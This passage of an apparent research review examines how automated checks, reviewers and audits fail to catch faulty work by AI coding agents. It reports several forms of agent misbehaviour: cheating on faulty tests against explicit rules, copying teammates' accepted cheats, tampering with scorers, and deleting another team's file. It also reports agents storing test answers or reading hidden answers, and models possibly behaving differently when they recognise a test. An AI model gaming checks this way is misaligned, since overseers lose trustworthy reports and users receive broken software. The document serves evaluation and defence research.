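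People defer in a similar way, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. A person who can't read the code also has little to judge it by except the list of passed checks. Jason Cohen studied code review at Cisco and reported in *Best Kept Secrets of Peer Code Review* (2006) that reviewers who read more than about 450 lines an hour usually found fewer defects than average. Lopopolo's team produced about a million lines in five months, or roughly 9,000 per working day. Reading that much at 450 lines an hour would take 20 hours a day, or nearly seven hours for each of the three original engineers. This leaves out code that the agents wrote and later replaced.

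Under that load, a reviewer has to be selective, and the obvious choice is to read whatever the checks have flagged. This is sensible if the checks catch most faults, but it also means that reviewers are least likely to see the faults that all the checks miss.

### Who checks the whole system

When several agents divide a job, each may check its own part while none checks the combined result. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of nine agents that all used the same Claude model. One agent on the team managed the project and split it into eight parts, and each of the others wrote one part.

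In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were told that the program should catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. The data made it impossible to do both, so the agents had to balance the two. The researchers ran most combinations of model and team structure about 30 times.

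| Model | Change in share of sepsis cases caught, team compared with single agent |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | −59 points |
| Opus 4.7 | −36 points |
| Opus 4.6 | −35 points |
| Opus 4.1 | about −5 points |
| Sonnet 4.6 | about −1 point |

More capable models did worse in teams on this task, but not in general. When the agents built a news recommender that had to limit misinformation, Mythos Preview fell short by 3 points and the other four models by 12 to 17. Testing a model alone, or in a team on one task, therefore gives little idea of how it will behave in a team on another.

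The researchers then required a reviewer to approve each part before its coder could finish it. They tried dedicated reviewers, fellow coders and the manager in this role, first with ordinary instructions and then with instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. None of these arrangements reliably closed the gap, even though every part of the finished program had passed a review.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to leave a problem to others when several could deal with it. A judge model read the agents' transcripts and recorded whether any agent had tested the complete program, noticed that it harmed patients and tried to fix it. Teams did each of these less often than single agents. Single agents caught 24 percentage points more sepsis cases on average, but the difference fell to 4 points after the researchers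 controlled for these behaviours.

This evidence is strong but circumstantial. The researchers did not assign the behaviours at random, so something else could have caused both the lack of testing and the missed cases. The link was also weaker in the recommender task, where it consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead, a coder who was responsible for the whole program and could edit any file. With this remedy, the share of sepsis cases caught was 32 percentage points higher than with the ordinary team. Unlike a reviewer of one part, the lead had a reason to run the whole program and the authority to fix what it found. A similar arrangement worked best when teams wrote consulting proposals. The study covers only Claude models. In the sepsis task, the safer programs necessarily cost more to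 run.

In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan described a human version of the problem. He argued that hiring more guards can make nuclear facilities less secure in three ways. One of the new guards may be working for thieves. Guards may become less careful because they rely on one another. And managers who feel better protected may take greater risks.

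Each has a rough counterpart in software. A new evaluator may open another route to a high score, and agents in a team may leave safety to each other. A team may respond to a new evaluator by merging larger changes or dropping human review, and can then release more faults even if the evaluator works well. Sagan argues that designers have to consider these reactions before adding a safeguard, but he does not rule out redundancy that helps.

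### How an accepted shortcut spreads

A shortcut that passes a check can also affect later work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to see how agents respond to one another's cheating. Each programming problem had one faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The rules forbade working around the tests and required agents to stop and report the problem if they could not complete the task. In most team experiments, agents could read a record of their teammates' code, with code that passed the visible tests labelled as accepted.

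When the record contained a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% of agents cheated, compared with 4% when it contained only honest work. The agents in these teams filled the record with their own submissions, so part of the gap may come from problems that were easier to cheat on. Vaid also ran experiments with planted records, which avoid this difficulty. The table shows the share of agents that cheated.

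| Model | No accepted cheat in the record | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |

Seeing an example of cheating clearly made agents more likely to cheat, but Luna often cheated without one. The acceptance rule seems to explain much of this unprompted cheating. When agents working alone read that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated. Among agents that had an empty team record and did not read this rule, only 4 of 68 cheated.

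In one experiment, a good reviewer did not stop cheating from spreading between agents. A judge model reviewed 172 cheats and approved only one, a false-pass rate of 0.6%, which is almost perfect by the usual measure. But the cheats stayed in the record, nearly all marked as rejected, and later agents could still see in the code a way to pass the test. Of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat, 59 cheated too.

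The order of events also mattered. After a warning from an honest teammate, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat was unlabelled in the record, but 82% did if it was already marked as accepted. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests, and relaying warnings before that decision.

The effect has limits. Most of the experiments used Luna, and every problem had a faulty test, though faulty tests are much less common in ordinary work. When a new agent took over with only its predecessor's notes, earlier exposure to a cheat made little difference on the next problem. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread from neighbour to neighbour on the first problem, but none of 3,055 agents cheated on the second. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all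 84 cases where it could see an accepted one.

Other studies suggest that the ranking of models depends on the setting. As Vaid notes, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* that Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. They also found that agents based on small open-weight models could spread cheating to stronger commercial models through shared code, memory and plans. On hard tasks, the cheating could intensify as work passed from agent to agent, because more persuasive justifications accumulated in the code. Coordinating agents sometimes favoured the cheating agents without cheating themselves.

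*Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?* (Mawer, 2026) looked for the same effect in conditions closer to everyday work, giving one agent a failing check in a small, purpose-built codebase. No honest solution could pass all the tests. In some versions, the code already contained a shortcut and a comment saying reviewers had approved it. Across 200 runs of Claude Code, no agent took a shortcut of this kind. For the 80 runs with the existing shortcut, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of about 4% on the rate of copying.

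This shows that an approved shortcut in a codebase does not necessarily corrupt every agent that reads it. It does not contradict the 94% figure, because Mawer tested only Claude models and Vaid's Claude model did not copy either.

However, none of those 80 runs removed the old shortcut. Leaving it alone is defensible, since the task was to fix something else and agents that rewrite unrelated code cause other problems. But the shortcut stays in the codebase with its note of approval, where an agent more inclined to copy may find it.

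### Newer models cheat less

The results Cawley covered come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the AI security company launched in December 2026. Its reward-hacking test measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, and the company keeps the test items private so they stay out of training data. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. For example, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was using.

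The table includes figures from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Of the 20 models tested, the seven with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI or Anthropic. A difference this large could matter more to a team than several extra evaluators. In the earlier example, 200 of 1,000 changes are faulty, and ten evaluators share a blind spot that contains a tenth of the faults. Suppose, as a worst case, that an agent cheats on 60% of the tasks it gets wrong and that every cheat passes all ten evaluators. Then 128 faulty changes and 479 sound ones pass, so 79% of the accepted work is sound. If the agent cheats on only 1% of those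 tasks, 22 faulty changes pass, nearly all of them honest mistakes in the shared blind spot, and 96% of the accepted work is sound.

The ranking compares different models, so it does not directly measure a decline over time, but other evidence points to one. OpenAI reports that in realistic browsing and workplace tests, GPT-6 Astra is significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions, such as getting around controls. Sol was among the models the UK institute caught trying to cheat in July, in 12.6% of runs, but those cybersecurity tasks differ too much from Gray Swan's for a direct comparison.

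Low rates in a test may also make a model look better than it is if the model recognises that it is being tested, as peralice's small experiment suggested for Fable 5.2. Private test items prevent a model from memorising the scenarios, but it may still recognise their style. Repeating Transluce's study of ordinary sessions with the newest models would better test whether the improvement carries over to real work.

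## Which added evaluations reduce error

Added evaluators can help developers train models to cheat less. For example, in *The Verification Horizon* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen team trained a coding model on real software issues and rewarded it for passing each project's tests. The model sometimes passed by finding the original fix, for instance in a human developer's pull request.

The team added a judge model that inspected the training tasks and filtered out those with unclear instructions or with tests that didn't match the instructions. Some of these tests required output that reproduced a typo. The team also built a monitor that logged the commands the model being trained ran, the sites it visited and the files it opened or edited. The monitor reduced the reward when these matched a list of known shortcuts. After each stretch of training, an AI reviewer searched recent attempts for new shortcuts,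 and the team added the recurring ones to the list.

The table compares training with and without the monitor, averaged over three benchmarks.

| Outcome | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed with no flagged shortcut | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed with a flagged shortcut | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Passed in total | 68.79% | 61.09% |

About 42 of every 100 passing solutions involved a flagged shortcut without the monitor, compared with about one in 100 with it. The monitor also lowered the total pass rate by nearly 8 points, so anyone who looked only at the tests would have preferred the model that cheated more.

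These figures may overstate the improvement, because the monitor that defined a clean solution also helped set the reward. A model that learned a shortcut missing from the list would count as clean. In the Gemini 4 Argon run, a similar penalty on written reasoning reduced mentions of shortcuts but apparently not the shortcuts themselves. The Qwen monitor is harder to evade this way because it records actions, and a model can't look up a published fix without opening a page or file. A separate check of the final model would still be better evidence.

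The Qwen team judges evaluators by three criteria. Scalability means that an evaluator can run as often as training requires. Faithfulness is how fully it captures what the user wants. Robustness is whether its verdicts stay correct, both on unusual or adversarial work and as the model gets better at raising the score. According to the team, most evaluators meet only two of these criteria. Tests scale and are fairly robust, but they cover little of what users want. Judge models scale and cover more, but a model in training can exploit them. Expert reviewers are faithful and robust, but they can't keep up with the volume.

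The team concludes that no fixed reward stays effective as models improve, so developers must keep updating their evaluators. Its own monitor needed new patterns throughout training. This conclusion goes beyond the experiments and may be too strong for narrow properties. For example, a valid proof that a login routine rejects every wrong password holds no matter how capable the model is.

The monitor helped because it examined how the model reached a solution, which the tests did not check, and because the team kept it up to date. Its weakness was that its verdicts fed back into training. More generally, the value of an added evaluator depends on whether it makes different mistakes from the existing evaluators, whether the agent can see or alter it, and whether its results feed back into the search for a higher score.

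### Whether it makes different mistakes

Some added checks remove most of the remaining errors and others remove none. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, started with a deliberately weak checker for arithmetic answers, which accepted the first number it found and passed 100 of 120 wrong answers. Requiring a marked final answer cut this to 28. A check for contradictory answers caught no more, and a stricter numerical tolerance caught the remaining 28. In a similar test on short programs, the first checker accepted any program that printed the expected text, and it passed 55 of 100 faulty programs. Requiring the program to return the right value cut this to 26, and hidden tests caught the rest.

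Ray wrote the wrong answers to match known weaknesses, so reaching zero does not mean the finished checkers were free of errors. Stricter checkers can also become too narrow. Ray ran 100 answers through two checkers based on open-source tools. Both accepted all 40 right answers, but the stricter one passed none of the 60 wrong answers, while the other passed ten. However, the stricter checker could interpret only 76% of the answers, against 90% for the other, so it might reject correct work in an unfamiliar format.

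Using a reviewing model from another company can also help find more errors. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, apparently all written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two reviews by the same model in fresh sessions found 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one of them with a different model's review raised this to 56.7%. Findings from two sessions of the same model overlapped by 52%, compared with 37% to 46% for sessions of different models.

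The gain may have come more from the second reviewer's ability than from its being a different model. The mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, GPT-5.4, and a cheap outside model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored no higher than the original model reviewing itself. During an audit, Song also found that many records of the same-model reviews lacked the raw output, and excluded one set whose origin was uncertain.

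Giving an evaluator new information can change its mistakes more reliably than changing the model behind it. When the Qwen team trained a model to build web pages, judges that saw only the code and screenshots gave higher scores to longer code, and the model learned to write longer code. The team then built a judge that operates each page in a browser, for example by clicking buttons and filling in forms. Training with this judge kept code length stable and raised test scores. In a separate experiment, the team generated four pages per task, selected among them with the new judge and trained an existing model on the selected pages. The model's score on a benchmark graded by people rose from 78 to 84. Those graders had no part in the selection, so the increase is better evidence of real improvement than the judge's own scores.

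Adding more criteria to the same judge is less promising. Wahi reports that a code-quality judge's exact agreement with the reference scores fell from 46.3% to 42.6% over four rounds of edits to its rubric. The next change left the rubric alone but made the judge write its reasoning before scoring, and agreement rose to 51.9%. Wahi's explanation is that a judge that scores first then invents reasons to support its score.

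With 54 code directories, that rise is five more exact matches than in the previous round and three more than at the start, so the result is only suggestive. But the change took little effort and required no additional evaluator.

The Qwen team saw something similar with an agent that grades whole programs. When told to test programs from end to end, write its own tests and read only the relevant code, the agent picked the best of up to four programs 67.4% of the time, up from 57.9%. A longer list of prohibitions and procedures then lowered the rate to 59.6%. Some of the drop may be noise, since another evaluator in the same study varied by about 10 points between runs.

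### Whether the agent can see or alter it

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how much visible tests can overstate the quality of an agent's work. Coding agents were given 30 large tasks, from a data-format parser to an operating-system kernel. They could repeatedly run a visible suite that tested each feature separately. A hidden suite tested the same features together, as the written specification said users would need them. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups one at a time, while a hidden test used all three in one query.

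Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but Claude Code's pass rate on the hidden tests was 43 to 48 percentage points lower with each of three search methods. The largest gaps grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in program size, and more search did not reliably close them. In one extreme case, an agent delivered a 2,900-line "compiler" that was a table of stored answers to the visible tests.

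Zhao and colleagues treat the whole gap as reward hacking, which seems too broad, because an agent that isn't gaming the tests but fails to make its features work together will show the same gap. Unlike the visible tests, the hidden ones checked features in combination, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of hiding the tests from the benefit of testing combinations. Either way, the hidden tests corrected false confidence that the visible ones had created.

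Secrecy works only if the agent can't reach the hidden material. After agents scored 100% by reading stored answers, Wahi began running them in an isolated environment without file access. In the revised prompt-rewriting loop, only a coordinator can run evaluations or edit files. One model diagnoses failures, another drafts prompt changes, and a judge model reviews the drafts.

Fixed rules check each draft before the judge sees it. They limit the number of edits and examples, search for instructions to read files or run commands, and confirm that the prompt still specifies the required output format. A draft that breaks a rule cannot go ahead, regardless of the judge's verdict. If the draft passes and the judge approves it, the coordinator applies the change, reruns the evaluation, and undoes the change if the pass rate on the training cases has fallen.

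Over about fifty iterations on ten evaluation suites, Wahi counts 13 rejections or reversions.

| Reason | Number |
|---|---|
| The pass rate fell after the change | 6 |
| The draft told the agent to read files or run commands | 3 |
| The draft contained too many examples | 2 |
| A placeholder replaced the scoring rubric | 1 |
| The agent passed an impossible case | 1 |

The total overstates the fixed rules' contribution. The two rejections over examples happened because the drafting model's instructions allowed three examples while the rule allowed one. The placeholder case seems to be the early incident in which, by Wahi's account, the gate promoted a broken prompt and a person caught it. Nearly half the total came from rerunning the evaluation, which measured the result of a change instead of judging its text.

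An accidentally impossible case had exposed the use of stored answers, and Wahi now plants cases on purpose that no honest analysis can pass. Any agent that passes one has probably seen the answers, so a perfect score triggers an investigation. The method can reveal leaks that nobody anticipated, although an agent could avoid detection by deliberately failing the planted case. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) applies the same idea to coding tasks. Leading models of the time often cheated on them, and the stronger ones generally cheated more. Husain and Shankar also distrust perfect scores. In *AI Evals*, they argue that a product passing every evaluation probably isn't being tested on hard enough cases, and that a 70% pass rate may be more informative.

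According to Wahi, three of the eleven observed kinds of failure have no mechanical remedy. For example, a judge may treat a stray punctuation mark as more serious than an illegal contract term, or reject a correct explanation because its wording differs from the reference. A fixed rule can't settle such cases because they depend on meaning.

### What randomly chosen tests can achieve

An evaluator can also publish how it will test without revealing which tests it will use. *Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models this as a game between an evaluator and a model developer. The evaluator knows only some of the tasks that matter to society. If it publishes a fixed set of tasks, the developer does best by training for those tasks and has no incentive to improve on any others.

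Suppose the evaluator instead announces that it will draw one task at random from a private collection. The company then does best by maximising its average performance over the tasks it thinks might come up, weighted by their estimated likelihood. These can include tasks that the evaluator doesn't have. Similarly, an agent that expected hidden tests of the login routine might handle a password of one space even if no test checked for that.

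Random testing gives the company the right incentives if its beliefs about the private collection match the real importance of each task. If it instead assumes that the private tasks resemble the public ones, it will train much as before. Truong and colleagues prove that the loss is at most proportional to the mismatch between the company's beliefs and the tasks' real importance.

Repeated testing gradually reveals the collection. If the company starts with accurate beliefs and the evaluator reveals k tasks in each of t rounds, the model's upper limit on the loss grows in proportion to

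kt / (kt + number of tasks that matter)

With 400 such tasks and ten revealed per round, this fraction is 2.4% after one round and 50% after 40. Revealing fewer tasks per round slows the leak but makes scores noisier, because the variance of an average score over k tasks is roughly proportional to 1/k. An evaluator that used one task per round would give the company little to learn from, but a single task's score would be a poor measure of the model's overall quality.

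The proposed remedy is for the evaluator to keep correcting its collection, using user complaints and audits to find missing tasks. In simulations based on 48 models' results on a standard question set, the loss kept rising if the evaluator never made corrections. With corrections, it rose at first and then fell. Outsiders also find it harder to check a private test for mistakes or bias, which matters if the results affect customers or regulation.

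### How repeated use wears out a held-out check

A held-out check loses value each time somebody uses its results to choose the next version, even if nobody sees the cases. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) demonstrates this with random data. The training and held-out sets had 10,000 records each. Every record had 10,000 random measurements and a random label, so no method could predict the labels of new records more than 50% of the time.

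A simulated analyst kept the measurements that seemed to predict the label in both the training and the held-out records. A predictor built from 500 of them scored over 63% on the held-out records. But the analyst had already used those records to choose the measurements, so they could no longer provide an independent test. A team that repeatedly adjusts an agent in response to its held-out score makes the same mistake.

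Counting the answers a team has received gives an upper limit on the chance that it will choose a version with a misleading score. Suppose any version chosen in advance has at most a one-in-a-million chance of getting a seriously misleading held-out score. Before choosing a version, the team receives ten yes-or-no answers about earlier ones. There are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible sequences of answers, and each might lead the team to a different version. The chance that the chosen version has a seriously misleading score is then at most 1,024 in a million, or about 0.1%. After 20 answers, the limit exceeds 100% and no longer guarantees anything.

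Answers that are nearly always the same provide less information. If at most two of the 20 answers are warnings, there are only 211 possible sequences, and the limit is about 0.02%.

Dwork and colleagues use this property to build a reusable held-out check. It compares a version's score on the visible data with its score on the held-out data. If the two are close, the check returns the visible score, which reveals only that the held-out score is close to it. If they are far apart, it returns the held-out score with random noise added. After a fixed number of these noisy answers, the check stops answering. In the random-data experiment, this prevented the false 63% result. The check can score a very large number of versions as long as few of them show a large difference between the two scores.

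The guarantee applies only when the held-out cases are independent random draws from the situations the team cares about. It also doesn't correct grading errors, so a held-out suite with the same blind spot as the visible one will give the same wrong result. Teams can still follow the principle by revealing little about the held-out results, recording how often they consult the suite and replacing it after heavy use.

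Wahi's loop splits the cases into training and held-out sets once, at the start, and reveals only the overall pass rate on the held-out set. In the largest suite, one run of changes raised the pass rate by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and 10.5 points on 19 held-out cases. Wahi considers this the only result in the report that supports a claim of general improvement. Even this evidence is weak, because the held-out gain was two cases. Most of the other held-out sets contained four to eight cases.

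The main drawback of withholding results is that honest agents have less to learn from. An agent that is told only "hidden tests failed" may spend hours searching for a fault that one failing example would have revealed. In the experiment by Ma and colleagues, agents that couldn't see the tests left more behaviours missing or wrong. A strict held-out check would also hide counterexamples like those agents received in *Agent-as-a-Verifier*.

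A team can limit this drawback by showing the agent a failed case, moving that case to the visible suite and writing a new hidden case to replace it, but someone then has to keep producing realistic cases. For judge models, Husain and Shankar suggest refining the judge on 40% to 45% of the labelled examples and saving a similar share for one final test.

### Auditing accepted work

Random audits avoid part of this problem because the system's new work keeps providing new cases. A reviewer picks merged changes at random and examines each one carefully, whether or not anything seems wrong with it.

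If 4% of accepted changes are faulty, the chance that none of n randomly chosen ones is faulty is 0.96ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at n = 74. A reviewer who checks 74 randomly chosen changes and finds no fault can therefore rule out a fault rate of 4% or more at 95% confidence, in line with the 3/n bound.

In the earlier example of ten evaluators with a shared blind spot, the team expected one in 50,000 accepted changes to be faulty, but 20 of the 499 were, or 4%. An audit of 74 accepted changes would have had about a 95% chance of finding at least one faulty change, and would have found three on average.

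Testing the evaluators separately can't reveal this rate. Each of the ten passes 37% of faulty changes. With ten such evaluators, anywhere from 0 to 74 of the 200 faulty changes could pass all ten, depending on how much the evaluators' mistakes overlap. The audit needs no assumption about the overlap, because it samples only changes that passed every evaluator.

The audit measures the share of accepted work that is faulty. The team must also sample rejected changes to find the joint false-pass rate, which is the share of faulty work that passes every evaluator. In the example, 180 of the 501 rejected changes are faulty, and another 20 faulty changes passed. The joint false-pass rate is therefore 20 out of 200, or 10%.

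A single fault among the 74 audited changes does not prove that the system is bad. If only 1% of accepted changes are faulty, the audit will find at least one fault slightly more than half the time. After one fault in 74, the 95% upper limit on the fault rate is just over 6%. An audit planned to tolerate one fault would need to review 117 changes to rule out a fault rate of 4%.

Drawing new samples until one is clean repeats the mistake of retrying until a test passes. If the true fault rate is 4%, a team that audits ten separate samples of 74 changes has about a 40% chance of finding at least one sample with no faults.

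Reading 74 of the pull requests that Lopopolo's team merged would take about 110 hours, compared with more than 2,200 hours for all of them. These estimates assume a reading speed of 450 lines an hour and an average of roughly 670 lines per pull request.

The calculation assumes that the reviewer recognises every fault. If the reviewer misses 30% of faults at random, a clean audit needs 106 changes instead of 74. No sample size is enough if the reviewer misses the same faults as the evaluators. A reviewer who checks the login patch against a description that mentions only an empty field may overlook a single space, as the evaluators did. It is therefore better for the reviewer to start from what users need and try the software. It is also better to hide the earlier verdicts so that the reviewer, whether a person or a model, does not defer to them.

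Husain and Shankar recommend that reviewers write free-form notes on at least 30 examples before looking at an AI agent's suggestions, because the suggestions can bias their judgment. They also warn that reviewers who focus on a rubric can miss problems it doesn't cover.

Reviewing suspicious work in addition to a random sample can find faults faster. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of errors in automated verifiers, cites a study in which answers that verifiers disagreed about were mostly incorrect. But these reviews can't replace the random sample. When a gate requires every evaluator to approve, the evaluators agreed on every faulty change that got through, so looking for disagreement would miss those faults.

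When an audit finds a fault, the team can add a test for it, and the next audit will cover newer changes. But if the team also trains the agent on the reviewer's verdicts, the agent may learn which faults the reviewer tends to miss.
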